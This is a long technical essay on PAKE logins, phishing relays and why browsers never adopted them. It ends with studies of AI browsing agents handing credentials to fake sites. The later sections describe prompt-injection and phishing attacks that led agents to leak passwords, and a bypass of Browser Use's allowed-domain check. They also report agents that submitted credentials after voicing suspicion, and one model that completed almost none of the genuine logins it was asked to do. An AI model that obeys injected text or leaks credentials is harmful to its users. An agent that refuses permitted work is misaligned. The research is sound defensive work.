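Suppose the traveller's client starts such a login at the fake site, rail-tickets.example. The fake site starts its own login at rail.example under her username and relays messages between the real site and her client. Her client's proof is genuine, so rail.example accepts it and sends a session cookie over its encrypted connection to the fake site. The fake site's operator still doesn't know the password, but is now logged in as the traveller.

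### Tying the proof to the site

The remedy is to include in the calculation something that differs between the fake site and the real one. *PAKE-based mutual HTTP authentication for preventing phishing attacks (Extended Abstract)*, an early account by Oiwa, Takagi and colleagues of their protocol, describes hashing the site's host name together with the password. On rail-tickets.example, the client then computes a different value from the one that rail.example expects, so the relayed login fails as if the traveller had typed the wrong password.

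The IETF published a later version in 2017 as an experimental protocol. As Oiwa and colleagues specify it, a typical first login takes three requests:

1. The client asks for a page, and the site replies that it requires a login.
2. The client sends the username and a key-exchange value, A. The site returns a value of its own, B, and a session number.
3. The client asks for the page again and includes its proof. The site checks it and returns the page with a proof of its own.

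If K is the shared key, i is a counter and t is the value that ties the login to the site, the proofs are

client: H(4, A, B, K, i, t)

site: H(3, A, B, K, i, t)

The numbers 4 and 3 keep the two proofs different, so neither side can return the other's proof as its own. If the site's proof is wrong, the client must discard the page. For later requests, the client sends a fresh proof with a new i, so the protocol doesn't need a cookie that a relay could copy. On a modest server, Oiwa and colleagues measured 132 milliseconds of processing for the first login and 0.4 milliseconds for a later request.

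A relay can't correct the t inside a proof, because it doesn't know K. There are three choices for t:

| Choice of t | Client on the fake site uses | rail.example expects | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | rail-tickets.example | rail.example | Authorities issue certificates for rail.example only to its owner |
| Certificate | Hash of the fake site's certificate | Hash of its own certificate | The private key of rail.example stays secret |
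| TLS connection | Value from the client's connection to the fake site | Value from the fake site's connection to rail.example | Both ends can obtain the value from their TLS software |

Oiwa and colleagues rank the connection strongest and the address weakest. An attacker who diverts the traveller's traffic and obtains a fraudulent certificate for rail.example would match the address but not the certificate. An attacker who has stolen the site's private key could present the right certificate but would still have two separate TLS connections.

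The strongest choice is the hardest to use because large sites often handle TLS on separate equipment, so the server that checks passwords can't see the secrets of the connection. That server can easily get the certificate's hash, though, because the certificate is public. The 2017 specification therefore requires the certificate method for encrypted sites that have a certificate, and allows the address alone only for unencrypted connections.

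*Secure modular password authentication for the web using channel bindings* (Manulis, Stebila and Denham, 2014) gave the first proofs for this general approach. In its construction, the client and the site set up an ordinary TLS connection and then run a password protocol inside it. The protocol succeeds only if both sides also supply the same tag, either a record of the TLS handshake or the server's certificate. The proofs rely on TLS to keep the traffic confidential and, when the tag is the certificate, also to show that the server holds the matching private key.

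These proofs support the design of the HTTP protocol but don't prove that protocol secure. They require a password protocol with a proven guarantee about tags. Manulis and colleagues proved this guarantee for one of their own protocols, but not for the PAKE that Oiwa's group used. The proofs also don't cover binding to an address. Manulis and colleagues did show that the approach was practical, with a Firefox extension that completed a login in under half a second without changing the browser's TLS software.

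The alternative is to run the PAKE as part of setting up the TLS connection, so that its key helps to encrypt the traffic and a relay can't read it. The older SRP standard works this way. *A Password Authenticated Key Exchange Extension for TLS 1.3* (Bauman, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this in the current version of TLS. It was still a working-group draft in July 2026.

### A PAKE alongside certificates

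Binding doesn't prevent reverse guessing. The fake site's operator knows its address, certificate and connection, so they can use the same t as the client and test a password as before. If the guess is right, they can log in to rail.example directly, without a relay. The 2017 specification discusses online guessing only as an attack on servers. Oiwa and colleagues describe using the password with their protocol as "always safe", even on a phishing site, but this overstates the protection for a weak password.

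Designers often present independence from certificates as an advantage of PAKEs. Bourdrez and colleagues, for example, say that OPAQUE lets the two sides authenticate each other "without reliance on PKI", the public-key infrastructure of certificates and the authorities that issue them. This helps when PKI fails. If an attacker steals a site's private key, or the client checks certificates incorrectly, a PAKE still keeps secret the password that a password form would give away. Christian and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clients require stronger proof of the server's identity by default and rely on the password alone only as a last resort.

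Their advice seems right for the web, because a client that checks certificates still has the PAKE's protection if the check fails. Manulis and colleagues likewise describe a PAKE run inside TLS as a supplement to certificates. Web pages can also load scripts from other servers, and a script from an unverified server could tamper with a page that the PAKE has authenticated. Oiwa and colleagues therefore require browsers that run scripts to verify the server's certificate.

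Suppose the traveller's client has saved a long random password with the name rail.example, and uses a PAKE bound to the site's certificate. At rail-tickets.example, the name doesn't match, so the client stops before the operator gets a single guess. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate for rail.example could pass the name check, but couldn't relay the login and would have almost no chance of guessing the password.

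## Why do web browsers not offer PAKE logins?

A PAKE protects a password only if the password goes into the PAKE. The traveller's client controls where a saved password is sent, but if she chooses where to type it herself, a fake site can show her an ordinary form that doesn't use the PAKE. Designers of login protocols have discussed this problem since at least 2008 without finding a solution that browser makers were willing to adopt.

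### A new kind of password field

The obvious way to bring PAKEs to the web is to add a new kind of form field. The train company would mark the password field at rail.example as a PAKE field, and the browser would run the protocol with whatever the traveller typed there.

Engler, Karlof and colleagues called this design dangerous in *Is it too late for PAKE?* (2009). The new field would protect people on honest sites, where they need it least, but the operator of rail-tickets.example writes the code for that page and can keep using the old kind of field, which may look exactly the same. A script on the page could also steal the password.

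The browser therefore needs a trusted path, a way to enter a password into the browser itself that a web page can neither read nor imitate. Hartman (2008), in *Requirements for Web Authentication Resistant to Phishing*, a draft written for the IETF, listed this among its requirements but did not require designers of new systems to follow them. Hartman also called it an open problem to design an interface in which people can tell the browser's own parts from those an attacker might control.

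A browser can stop a page from reading the password by having people type it into the browser itself. Eric Rescorla, a co-author of the TLS standard, wrote on the TLS working group's mailing list that this is technically straightforward. He added that such a login is still open to phishing, because it is very hard to train people to type their passwords nowhere else (Rescorla, 2025).

### A box in the browser's frame

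A browser could put a password box in its frame, the area around the page that holds the address bar and buttons. A page can't draw in the frame or read what someone types there, but it can draw a copy of the box inside its own area.

Engler and colleagues looked at two versions of this idea. In one, the box appears only when the browser detects a login page or the user asks to log in. Min Wu, Robert Miller and Greg Little had built a similar login sidebar, called Web Wallet, and tested it on users. The results suggested that an attacker could defeat it by imitating the sidebar within the page.

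In the other version, the box is always visible, so people know where to find it. This takes up space in every window, and the Web Wallet study suggests it may not work either. In one simulated attack, the page showed a copy of the trusted interface, and then the real one appeared. Some users took the duplicate for a browser error and closed the real one. Engler and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened.

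The browser could make its box harder to copy by showing a picture that the traveller chose. A fake site wouldn't have the picture to show, and couldn't fetch it from rail.example, because the picture never leaves her computer. With SiteKey, fake sites could fetch the picture from the real site. The traveller would still have to notice when the picture was missing. Hartman cites research suggesting that people often ignore such signs, and adds that an attacker can usually blame any difference on something like a system upgrade.

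### A reserved key

The browser could instead reserve a key or key combination, as Windows reserves Ctrl+Alt+Del. The traveller would press it before entering her password, and the browser would then intercept her typing until she finished or open a trusted box for the password. This would protect her even on a fake site, because scripts on the page would not receive the keystrokes.

A user may forget to press the key, or not bother, and nothing warns her if she types her password straight into the page. Engler and colleagues call this an omission error.

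The browser also has to show her that it has taken over the keyboard, and a page can imitate that too. For example, rail-tickets.example could display a message that secure entry is already on, so she sees no need to press anything. Engler and colleagues thought the Web Wallet results made this attack plausible, but they still considered reserved keys promising. They also mentioned trusted paths built on special hardware but did not examine them in detail.

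### Old forms and failed logins

Even a good trusted path would have to coexist with ordinary forms for years. Engler and colleagues give the example of someone with a PAKE-enabled browser at home and an old copy of Internet Explorer at work. She would have to enter the same password for the same site in the browser's box at home and in the page's form at work. They conclude that a site can be sure of getting users' attention only after it has removed the form completely.

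Hartman reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He assumed that an attacker can persuade people to do anything on a fake site that they would do on the real one. If rail.example sometimes accepts a password typed into the page, rail-tickets.example can ask for one in the same way. He suggested that one approach is to make it impossible for users of the new system to give their password even to the real site.

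That would help, but I doubt one site could achieve much alone. The traveller learns her habits from all the sites she uses, and Engler and colleagues expected many never to adopt a PAKE. Password reuse makes this worse because, as Hartman points out, an attacker who captures a password meant for a site with the old system can try it on sites that use the new one.

People could learn a single habit if they typed every password into the browser's box and the browser passed it to the ordinary login form on sites without a PAKE. The browser would have to recognise those forms reliably, which is difficult when scripts build them. It would also have to make clear which logins the PAKE protected. Otherwise a fake site could pose as one of the many sites without a PAKE, and the browser would give it the password.

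A failed login may also lead users to expose their passwords. If the traveller uses the trusted box on rail-tickets.example, the protocol fails, as it should, and the PAKE protects her password. But if the same page has an ordinary form, she may try that next and give the password away.

A clear error message might stop her, but the browser may not be able to identify the cause. Engler and colleagues list four possibilities: a network or server fault, a wrong username or password, a fake site, and a site that doesn't support PAKEs. The browser can easily detect a broken connection. A typing error and a fake site are harder to tell apart, because both leave the two sides with different keys.

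They suggest that the browser could store a few bits of a hash of the username and password for each site. If the traveller mistypes her password, the new hash usually won't match the stored bits, and the browser can prompt her to try again. With four bits, which have 16 possible values, about one typing error in 16 would match by chance. If the bits match, the password is probably right and the site is suspect, unless she has changed her password on another device.

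Storing the whole hash would remove that uncertainty, but a thief who took the laptop could then test guesses against it offline. With only four bits stored, the thief could cut a list of a million candidate passwords to about 62,500 but would have to test those some other way.

### A PAKE in the page's own script

A website can use SRP or OPAQUE without browser support by sending a script with its login page that reads the password field and runs the protocol with the server. On rail.example, this could keep the password from reaching the company's servers, which might otherwise log it by accident. OPAQUE can do this even during registration.

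A PAKE run by a page's own script gives no protection against a fake page, because each site supplies its own script. When the traveller opens rail-tickets.example, her browser runs code written by the site's operator. That code can send the operator her password as she types, whether or not it also runs a PAKE. She sees a password field and a button in either case, and the browser cannot determine what the script is supposed to do.

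The same problem arises if an attacker breaks into the real site and changes its script, because the traveller's browser downloads the script on a later visit and runs the altered version. A PAKE in the page therefore protects a password from an honest server's mistakes only if that server sends an unaltered script.

Manulis and colleagues ran into a related limit when they looked for a design that needed no change to the browser. Their client runs a PAKE tied to the site's domain name, then sends the resulting key over an ordinary TLS connection to prove who the user is. Whoever is at the other end receives the key, so the design depends on certificates and on the domain name system, which directs the client to the right server. They built this version as an Android app, and a login took less than 2.5 seconds. Unlike a script on a page, an installed app doesn't come from the site the user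 is visiting, but the user still has to enter the password in the app rather than on the page.

### Inside TLS or inside HTTP

Suppose browser makers had solved the interface problem. They would still have had to decide where the protocol should run.

One answer is TLS-SRP, which the IETF published in 2007 as RFC 5054. It runs SRP as part of setting up the encrypted connection, so in principle any program that uses TLS could have password logins without designing its own. An attacker who has diverted the traveller's traffic also can't complete the connection without the password, even if the traveller misses a certificate warning.

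On the web, however, the browser sets up the connection before it loads the page. It would therefore need a username and password before it had shown the traveller anything from rail.example, even if she only wanted to see a timetable. Trevor Perrin, who co-wrote RFC 5054, acknowledged this problem in an email exchange titled *Use cases for PAKE?* (2014). He wrote that the password step came too early in the connection, that the username travelled unencrypted, and that the machine handling TLS was the wrong place to identify a customer.

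That last objection matters most to large sites, where separate machines called load balancers often handle TLS and pass each request to the servers that manage the accounts. With TLS-SRP, the load balancer would need the customers' verifiers and would have to send the other servers the identity of each logged-in customer. Engler and colleagues expected this to require new protocols between the machines, and Manulis and colleagues warned that sites might have to rebuild much of their systems.

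One domain can also host many separate groups of accounts. Engler and colleagues give the example of Google Apps, where each customer organisation had its own usernames on google.com. Browsers normally reuse one TLS connection for every request to a domain, but TLS-SRP would need a separate connection for each organisation.

The other answer is to run the PAKE inside HTTP, as Oiwa's group did. The site's own software then controls the login, and the load balancer can pass the messages along like any others. The early version that Engler and colleagues examined was weaker against diverted traffic, because an attacker could relay the traveller's login if she clicked through a certificate warning. Engler's group suggested refusing PAKE logins on connections with invalid certificates, which would exclude sites that sign their own certificates.

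Neither approach reached ordinary users. In 2016, Manulis and colleagues found several implementations of TLS-SRP but none in a major browser or web server.

### What websites would give up

Patents were another obstacle. Hartman wrote in 2008 that intellectual property problems tended to hold back protocols of this kind. By 2016, according to Manulis and colleagues, some of the US patents on PAKEs had recently expired. There is little sign that browser makers became more interested as the patents ran out, which suggests that patents were not the main obstacle.

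Rescorla argues in Educated Guesswork that the main problem is the user interface. Browsers have had their own password dialog since the early web. It takes over the window and looks nothing like the site that requested it, and Rescorla finds it hideous. Designers could improve it with a lot of work, but a site would still have much less control over its login page than it has today.

Companies care about that control because a login page carries their branding and its messages help customers who have trouble getting in. Engler and colleagues considered letting sites put a logo in the trusted box, but a fake site could then put a well-known logo there. Custom error messages are also risky. If rail-tickets.example could write the message that follows a failed login, it could tell the traveller to use the form on the page instead.

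Sites would face these drawbacks immediately, while the benefit would depend on how their customers behaved. Codes from a phone app protect the account less thoroughly, but a site can add them without any change to the browser, which helps explain why they spread and PAKEs didn't.

Engler and colleagues thought that a PAKE might at least give security-conscious people an easier way to check a site, because a successful login would mean that it was probably the right one. This seems true, but it is a weak reason for every site to change its login page, since these users are already the most likely to look at the address.

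### The standards in late 2026

Work on PAKE protocols has continued, though mostly for purposes other than browser logins. OPAQUE was published as an RFC in July 2025. The RFC specifies the cryptography but not how a browser should collect the password.

RFC 5054 doesn't work with TLS 1.3, the current version, because it relies on two messages that TLS 1.3 removed. TLS 1.3 lets two parties connect using a secret they already share, but an attacker can test guesses against one of the values they exchange, so the secret has to be a long random key rather than an ordinary password.

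Bauman and colleagues, who work at Apple and Google, propose to fill this gap. In their draft, a connection works as follows:

1. The client's opening message contains its username and a first PAKE message for each protocol it is willing to use.
2. The server chooses one of the protocols and replies with its own PAKE message.
3. Both sides combine the secret from the PAKE with the one from the usual TLS key exchange and derive the connection's keys from the two.
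4. The messages that normally finish a TLS handshake also serve as key confirmation.

A client can also require a certificate from the server, which stops someone who knows only the password from posing as the server. The draft advises clients to count each invalid reply from a server as a failed login and to limit such failures, which would slow reverse online guessing. Eavesdroppers can see the username unless the client encrypts its opening message with another TLS extension.

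The IETF's TLS working group adopted the proposal, and Bauman and colleagues posted the first working-group version in September 2025. The July 2026 version expires on 7 January 2027 unless they replace it. It carries a warning that it has had little security analysis, and it lists two points that still need formal study, both about how the handshake replaces the usual key confirmation.

In *TLS 1.3 PAKE authentication extension*, a set of slides from March 2025, Bauman, Benjamin and colleagues named device setup and pairing among the intended uses of the extension and wrote that they were "NOT aiming for general web login use case". They repeated this in July, and the IETF (2025) minutes of that month's meeting also list general web uses as out of scope.

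David Benjamin, the co-author from Google, also works on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. He wrote in the mailing-list discussion with Rescorla that a PAKE inside TLS would not be a good fit for a "web-like context", even if people wanted some kind of PAKE there. One of the draft's two implementations is in BoringSSL, the TLS library that Chrome uses, but no major browser, including Chrome, appears to have plans to offer PAKE logins.

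A separate draft, *PAKE Extension for TLS Exported Authenticator* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025), proposes using a PAKE with a TLS feature that lets the parties authenticate after the connection is running. This might avoid asking for the password too early, but it would not give people a trusted place to type it. The draft was due to expire in April 2026.

Quantum computers add another difficulty, because an attacker could record a login today and decrypt it once a large enough one exists. TLS can protect the traffic with a quantum-resistant key exchange, but Bauman and colleagues warn that this doesn't protect the password if the PAKE itself uses older cryptography. The recorded PAKE messages might still reveal it.

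OPAQUE is hard to upgrade to resist quantum attacks. Vos and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that nobody knew of an efficient quantum-resistant replacement for its central component, the oblivious pseudorandom function. Their alternative, CPaceOQUAKE+, runs two PAKEs in sequence: CPace, which uses conventional cryptography, and then OQUAKE+, which is meant to resist quantum attacks. The second run takes as input both the password and the secret produced by the first. An attacker would therefore have to break both PAKEs to test password guesses offline, whereas if they ran in parallel, breaking either one would be enough.

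The combined protocol needs more messages than the TLS 1.3 extension allows, so Bauman and colleagues have the client and server run it first and then use the result as the long random key that TLS 1.3 already accepts. Vos and colleagues updated their draft in July 2026, and that version also expires in January 2027.

### Where people already use PAKEs

PAKEs are more widely used outside the browser. Modern Wi-Fi uses one, as do password managers such as 1Password. In 2014, Perrin mentioned online backups and device pairing as specialised uses. Educated Guesswork says Apple uses SRP in similar cases, where two devices start with a short secret and need a secure connection.

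Dan Harkins, who proposed PAKE options for an earlier version of TLS, agreed with critics that using a PAKE in a browser was not a good idea, but replied that there is more to networking than the web.

PAKEs can also fail to catch on outside the browser. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, once contained code for a PAKE called J-PAKE. Perrin noted that the standard version left it switched off and that the developers removed it in early 2014. SSH users often log in with key pairs, so they may have had little need for a better way to use passwords.

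Most successful uses of PAKEs have a simpler interface. When someone joins a Wi-Fi network or unlocks a password manager, the device or app normally provides the password box, rather than a website. An attacker may still imitate the box elsewhere, but the user doesn't have to choose between a browser's box and a different form on every site. Rescorla gives the example of email programs, which usually ask for the password in their own dialog box. An email program could switch to a PAKE without changing the box.

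## Does the protection hold when an AI agent handles the password?

The interface problem that kept PAKEs out of browsers could be easier to solve for agents than for people, because an agent has no old habits to unlearn and its developers decide how it receives and can use a password. How much protection the traveller gets depends on where the developers put her password.

In the simplest setup, the password is in the model's context and the model can type it into any form, so a PAKE protects very little. In a more careful setup, the model receives only a placeholder and other software types the real password. Safety then depends on how well that software checks the destination. The PAKE's guarantee holds only if a component of the browser or password manager stores the password, runs the protocol itself and never passes the password to the model.

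### A password the model can read

Suppose the traveller asks her agent for a seat to Edinburgh and includes her username and password for rail.example in the request. The agent's software lets the model log in with a PAKE or type text into a field.

At rail-tickets.example, the operator shows an ordinary login form and never offers a PAKE. The model reads the form, finds the password in its context and outputs an action that types it in. The operator receives the password, as it would if the traveller had typed it herself.

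The security proofs for PAKEs assume an honest client, and a model with the password in its context doesn't meet that assumption. It can put the password into any action that accepts text, including a web address, a search box or an email. Adding a separate action for PAKE logins doesn't remove those other actions. Even a model that usually behaves well isn't enough, because the attacker writes some of the text that determines what it does next.

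The LoginTrap experiments by Guo and colleagues show how often agents can fall for this. The researchers copied 80 real web pages and took 1,175 ordinary tasks for them, such as finding or comparing information, from the Mind2Web benchmark. They gave the agents invented personal data as background for each task and added a pop-up to each page that made logging in look necessary. The agent could close the pop-up, and its text did not depend on the task or the agent's design. Across four models, the agents entered the fake login path in 93% of runs and gave up sensitive data in 86%. On every page, each model gave up data at least once in nine attempts.

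The agent's design made some difference. When Guo and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o, in three different agents, the attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89%. The researchers suggest that the component one agent, Skyvern, uses to validate progress on the task may even help the attack, because once the login is part of the plan, the agent works to complete it.

All the secrets in these experiments were in the agents' context, and no run involved a PAKE. The results therefore measure how readily a model reveals what it can read. A PAKE login would have changed them only if the agents had used it instead of the form they were shown. Guo and colleagues also counted any sensitive data, not just passwords, and newer models have come out since their tests.

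Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, found something similar with GPT-4o in five agent frameworks. Their pages used tricks often played on people, such as false urgency, promised rewards and forged identities. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases on average, but some of those successes were unsafe downloads or unnecessary permissions, so the figure isn't a rate of password theft. The researchers also built a module that compares the page and the agent's next action with the user's goal, which cut the success rate by up to 78.1% on average.

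### Newer models

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, several of them more recent, on fictional websites. In one setting, the user gave the agent a link and told it to log in. In the other, the agent had the user's account details and was sorting an inbox, and nobody told it to log in anywhere. The study counted a leak only when the agent submitted account information to an unsafe destination. It paired the phishing cases with genuine requests to see whether the agent still did its job. The table gives the results for six of the models.

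| Model | Leaked when told to log in | Leaked while sorting an inbox | Submitted nothing on genuine inbox requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The low leak rates in the inbox setting came partly from inaction. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever gave data to a phishing site there, but it also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the genuine cases.

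The averages also combine different kinds of deception. When told to log in, Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain but in 90.6% of cases with the right domain and an unencrypted connection. According to Ahmed and colleagues, agents that check a destination tend to compare only domain names. Even if the name is correct, someone who controls the network could read a password typed into a form on an unencrypted connection. A PAKE would keep the password from that attacker if the agent used the PAKE.

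When GPT-5-mini was told the official domain and instructed to compare it with the site's domain, its leak rate in the directed phishing cases fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. It also completed more genuine logins. But the model still had the password and could leak it.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and tested six models on them, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents fell for only 7% of the credential-phishing cases, and they never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase that the user had supplied in the instructions. However, they went ahead in 28% of the cases that involved a payment.

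GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 6% of the credential-phishing cases in ScamWorld but leaked credentials in about half of the directed phishing cases in CredLeakBench, so the setup matters. Every ScamWorld site showed a sign of the fraud before the agent's final action, and the scams were aimed at people. In CredLeakBench, a phishing site might differ from the real one by a single character, and the user had told the agent to log in there. Phishers can choose the conditions that suit them, so the ScamWorld rate is a poor guide to what a careful attacker could achieve.

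Recognising a scam doesn't always stop an agent from going along with it. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, gave four agents a user's personal data, including a password, and sent them to 91 scam sites. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that the agents sent critical personal information in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had voiced suspicion, and in 66.1% of the others. Similarly, in 45% of the scams that succeeded in ScamWorld, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step.

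A PAKE protects a password much better than any of these models did. With a PAKE, a fake site that gets one guess at a password with 10 bits of security, the estimate used earlier for popular passwords, succeeds about 0.1% of the time. The lowest leak rate in the table is about 18 times that.

A password in the model's context can also leak without a login page. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis connected an agent built on the OpenClaw platform to a test inbox containing mock credentials. In an email from an outside Gmail account, a supposed team leader dealing with an emergency asked for access to a system. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and login details for a server, even though it had instructions to verify people's identities before acting on sensitive requests.

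The same agent did better with fake web pages. On a page offering a gift card, it entered made-up credentials instead of its real ones. Varonis also reports that it reliably handled imitation login pages. These were only a few scenarios, but the email case shows that protecting logins alone is not enough, because even a perfect PAKE at every website would not have stopped the agent from putting the credentials in a reply.

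### A placeholder for the password

A placeholder keeps the password's characters hidden from the model, so injected instructions can't make the model write them out. The traveller's agent software stores the real password under a name such as rail_password, and the model sees only that name. To log in, the model outputs an action that puts rail_password in a field, and the software substitutes the real password after the model's turn ends.

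Injected instructions can still influence where the model uses the placeholder. If the software replaces the placeholder with the password on any page, the operator of rail-tickets.example gets the password as easily as before, whereas a PAKE client run on that site would give the operator only one guess at it. Even at rail.example, the software types the password into the page, where the site's scripts can read it, so it isn't acting as an honest PAKE client.

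Mudryi and colleagues audited an early version of this scheme in Browser Use, a popular open-source framework for browsing agents. Developers could restrict an agent to a list of allowed domains, but the auditors found a way past the check. The software mishandled web addresses that contained user information, according to *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw.

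Mudryi and colleagues also demonstrated credential theft. They gave an agent a stored username and password and asked it to read reports on a GitHub page. Instructions injected into one report sent the agent to a site the researchers controlled and told it to submit the credentials there. The researchers hadn't set any allowed domains, so the demonstration shows the danger of using placeholders without a destination check, not a second way past the check.

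In Browser Use, the model now calls a function with the name of the secret, and the old placeholder text no longer has any effect. Before typing a secret that belongs to a particular domain, the software checks the address of the frame that will receive it, since a frame is a part of a page that may come from another site. The software gets this address from the browser, not from the page's scripts, and types nothing if it can't establish the address. Authorising a shop's address therefore doesn't authorise an unrelated company's frame inside the shop's page. Browser Use advises developers to list only the providers they want to receive the secret.

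Keeping the password from the model has proved harder. Aikido (2025), a security company, found that versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0 of the software could include real passwords in the record of past actions sent to the model. Version 0.11.1 fixed this. The current software searches the text it returns to the model for stored secrets, including reversed or encoded forms, and replaces each with the secret's name.

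The placeholder that stands in for a password does not hide it in screenshots. If the agent types the password into a field that displays its contents, the model can read it in the next image. Code that the model writes can also read the stored values, and Browser Use warns that its design is "not a sandbox". Once the password has entered the model's context by either route, the placeholder no longer protects it.

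### A second model in charge of the passwords

Some designs give the passwords to a separate agent. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested a team of agents in which only one, the Credential Manager, could read the user's saved logins. The others had to ask it for help. But the Credential Manager was also a language model, and no fixed rule limited where it could send a password.

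The user's task was to answer an email and visit a product link in it. The link led to a fake Amazon login page at ebuy.shop. Malla and Siby ran the test 288 times with four models, using the team in half the runs and a single agent with the same tools in the other half. In 241 runs, the fake site received the full Amazon username and password.

The separate agent did not help. Based on the percentages for each model, the team leaked the full login in 130 of its 144 runs, and the single agent leaked it in 111. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, which leaked the login in 11% of runs as a single agent and 69% as a team. The other three models leaked it in at least 92% of runs in either arrangement.

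Malla and Siby attribute this partly to how requests pass between agents. One agent read the email, another opened the shop and decided it needed an Amazon login, and the Credential Manager received only the request for that login. Each handover left out some of the context that might have made the page look suspicious. The Credential Manager also trusted a request from a teammate.

In five runs, an agent said that the page's title didn't match its address. In three of these, it looked for a login saved for ebuy.shop, found none, then fetched and submitted the Amazon login anyway. An ordinary program that looks up passwords by address would have stopped when it found nothing. Malla and Siby likewise conclude that such systems need fixed controls that don't depend on the model's reasoning.

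### A component that runs the PAKE

Suppose instead that the traveller's password manager contains an ordinary program that runs the PAKE. A login to rail.example could then work as follows:

1. The model reaches the login page and calls a login function. The call contains neither a password nor an address.
2. The component gets the site's address from the browser and looks for a password saved under that address.
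3. The component runs the PAKE with the site, including the site's certificate in the calculation, and checks the site's proof.
4. The browser receives the session, and the model learns only whether the login succeeded.

The honest-client assumption applies to the login component, which behaves the same way whatever the page contains. The model is outside the protocol. Even if injected instructions take over the model completely, as long as they can only make it call the login function, the attacker can do no more than start extra runs of the protocol, which the proofs already allow for.

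At rail-tickets.example, the component finds no saved password and stops. It should also limit failed attempts, in case injected instructions lead the model to call the function repeatedly.

None of the researchers mentioned here tested an agent with a PAKE, so the case for this arrangement rests on the protocols' proofs and on how the software would work. It also depends on several conditions that a real product could easily fail to meet.

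The component must not fall back to entering the password in an ordinary form. Otherwise a fake site could get the password by pretending not to support PAKE, as it could with a browser's password box. The address check would normally prevent this, but the PAKE is supposed to protect the password even when that check fails. The component should therefore record that the password for rail.example is for PAKE logins only, and never type it into a page.

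The protection also depends on the model having no other way to reach the password. If the model's own code can read the component's memory, the model can bypass the protocol, a risk Browser Use warns about for its stored secrets. The same is true if the traveller once emailed the password to herself and the agent can search her inbox.

Registering at a fake site still exposes a weak password to offline guessing, so the component should generate a new random password for each site. It should never reuse the rail.example password, even if the new page looks like the train company's.

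### A trusted path without a person

Engler and colleagues worried that people would forget to use the browser's password box or mistake a copy for the real one. An agent's developers can avoid both problems because they can use software to stop the agent from ever typing a password, which they can't do with a person.

PAKE protects the password well if the model never receives it. A fake site might persuade the model to ignore the login function and use the form on the page, but the model would have no password to type there. If the model calls the function instead, the component refuses or the PAKE fails without revealing the password. In either case the agent fails to make the booking, but it doesn't give away the password, as a person might by forgetting to use the trusted box.

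The login function also avoids the problem of imitation. An agent that works from screenshots could mistake a picture of a password box for a real one, as a person could, because the two look alike. A page can describe the login function or include instructions not to use it, but the page can't replace it with its own function, because the agent's software determines which functions exist.

A ban is less reliable if the model still knows the password. Anthropic lists "Inputting sensitive data" among the things that Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, is prohibited from doing. Such a ban can be an instruction to the model or a limit in the surrounding software. The Varonis agent sent the credentials despite having explicit instructions.

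Software can enforce a ban only if it can recognise what to block. It could refuse to type into password fields, but the operator of a fake site can use a plain text field instead. It could compare the agent's output with the stored password, but it would have to recognise altered versions and check emails and web addresses as well as forms. Keeping the password from the model avoids these problems. 1Password already does this for Claude, although it fills in the login rather than running a PAKE with the website.

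Refusing to log in at a phishing site still leaves the traveller without a ticket. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents that encountered a phishing link could complete the genuine login at a trusted address instead. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did so in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this test, but it never completed the login either. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases when the stored account record contained the full login address, and in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. A component that refuses to log in at rail-tickets.example could therefore help by offering to open the saved address for rail.example.

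The traveller herself also needs a trusted path to the component, at least when she first saves her password. Suppose the agent believes a page on the fake site that says her saved login has expired, and asks her in the chat to retype her password. She may trust the chat window because it belongs to her own software, but anything she types there enters the model context. The component should accept passwords only in its own window, and she would have to learn never to give one to the agent. People have struggled to learn such rules for websites, but she would have to remember only one chat window, not a different form on every site.

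## What can injected instructions do after a genuine login?

A PAKE ends when the session begins. Suppose the traveller's agent logs in to the real rail.example through a component that never shows the model her password, and then reads a passenger's review that contains injected instructions. Those instructions could lead the agent to change the email address on her account or spend money from her stored card, even though her password stays secret.

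Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on a product whose login does use a PAKE.

### How 1Password signs its users in

1Password keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. It chose SRP for signing in because it wanted a login that would not send the password to its server or rely on TLS alone, according to *A modern approach to authentication*, a chapter of its security design.

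With SRP alone, a thief who stole the server's verifiers could use them to test password guesses. 1Password therefore gives each customer a random 128-bit Secret Key, and the client derives its login secret from both the password and the Secret Key. The thief would then have to guess both. This also makes reverse online guessing infeasible for a fake site, even if the customer chose a weak password.

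After the login, the client and the server encrypt their messages with the key from SRP, in addition to TLS encryption. An attacker who relayed the login therefore could not read the messages that followed. The vault also has its own encryption, and only the customer's device can decrypt the vault. 1Password describes SRP on its support site as the way customers sign in to their accounts, so it covers the vault's web page as well as the apps.

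### One calendar invitation

In September 2025, the AI company Perplexity announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension to Comet, Perplexity's own browser with a built-in agent. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two attacks on this combination. The researchers reported them to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025 and published them in 2026, after both companies had responded.

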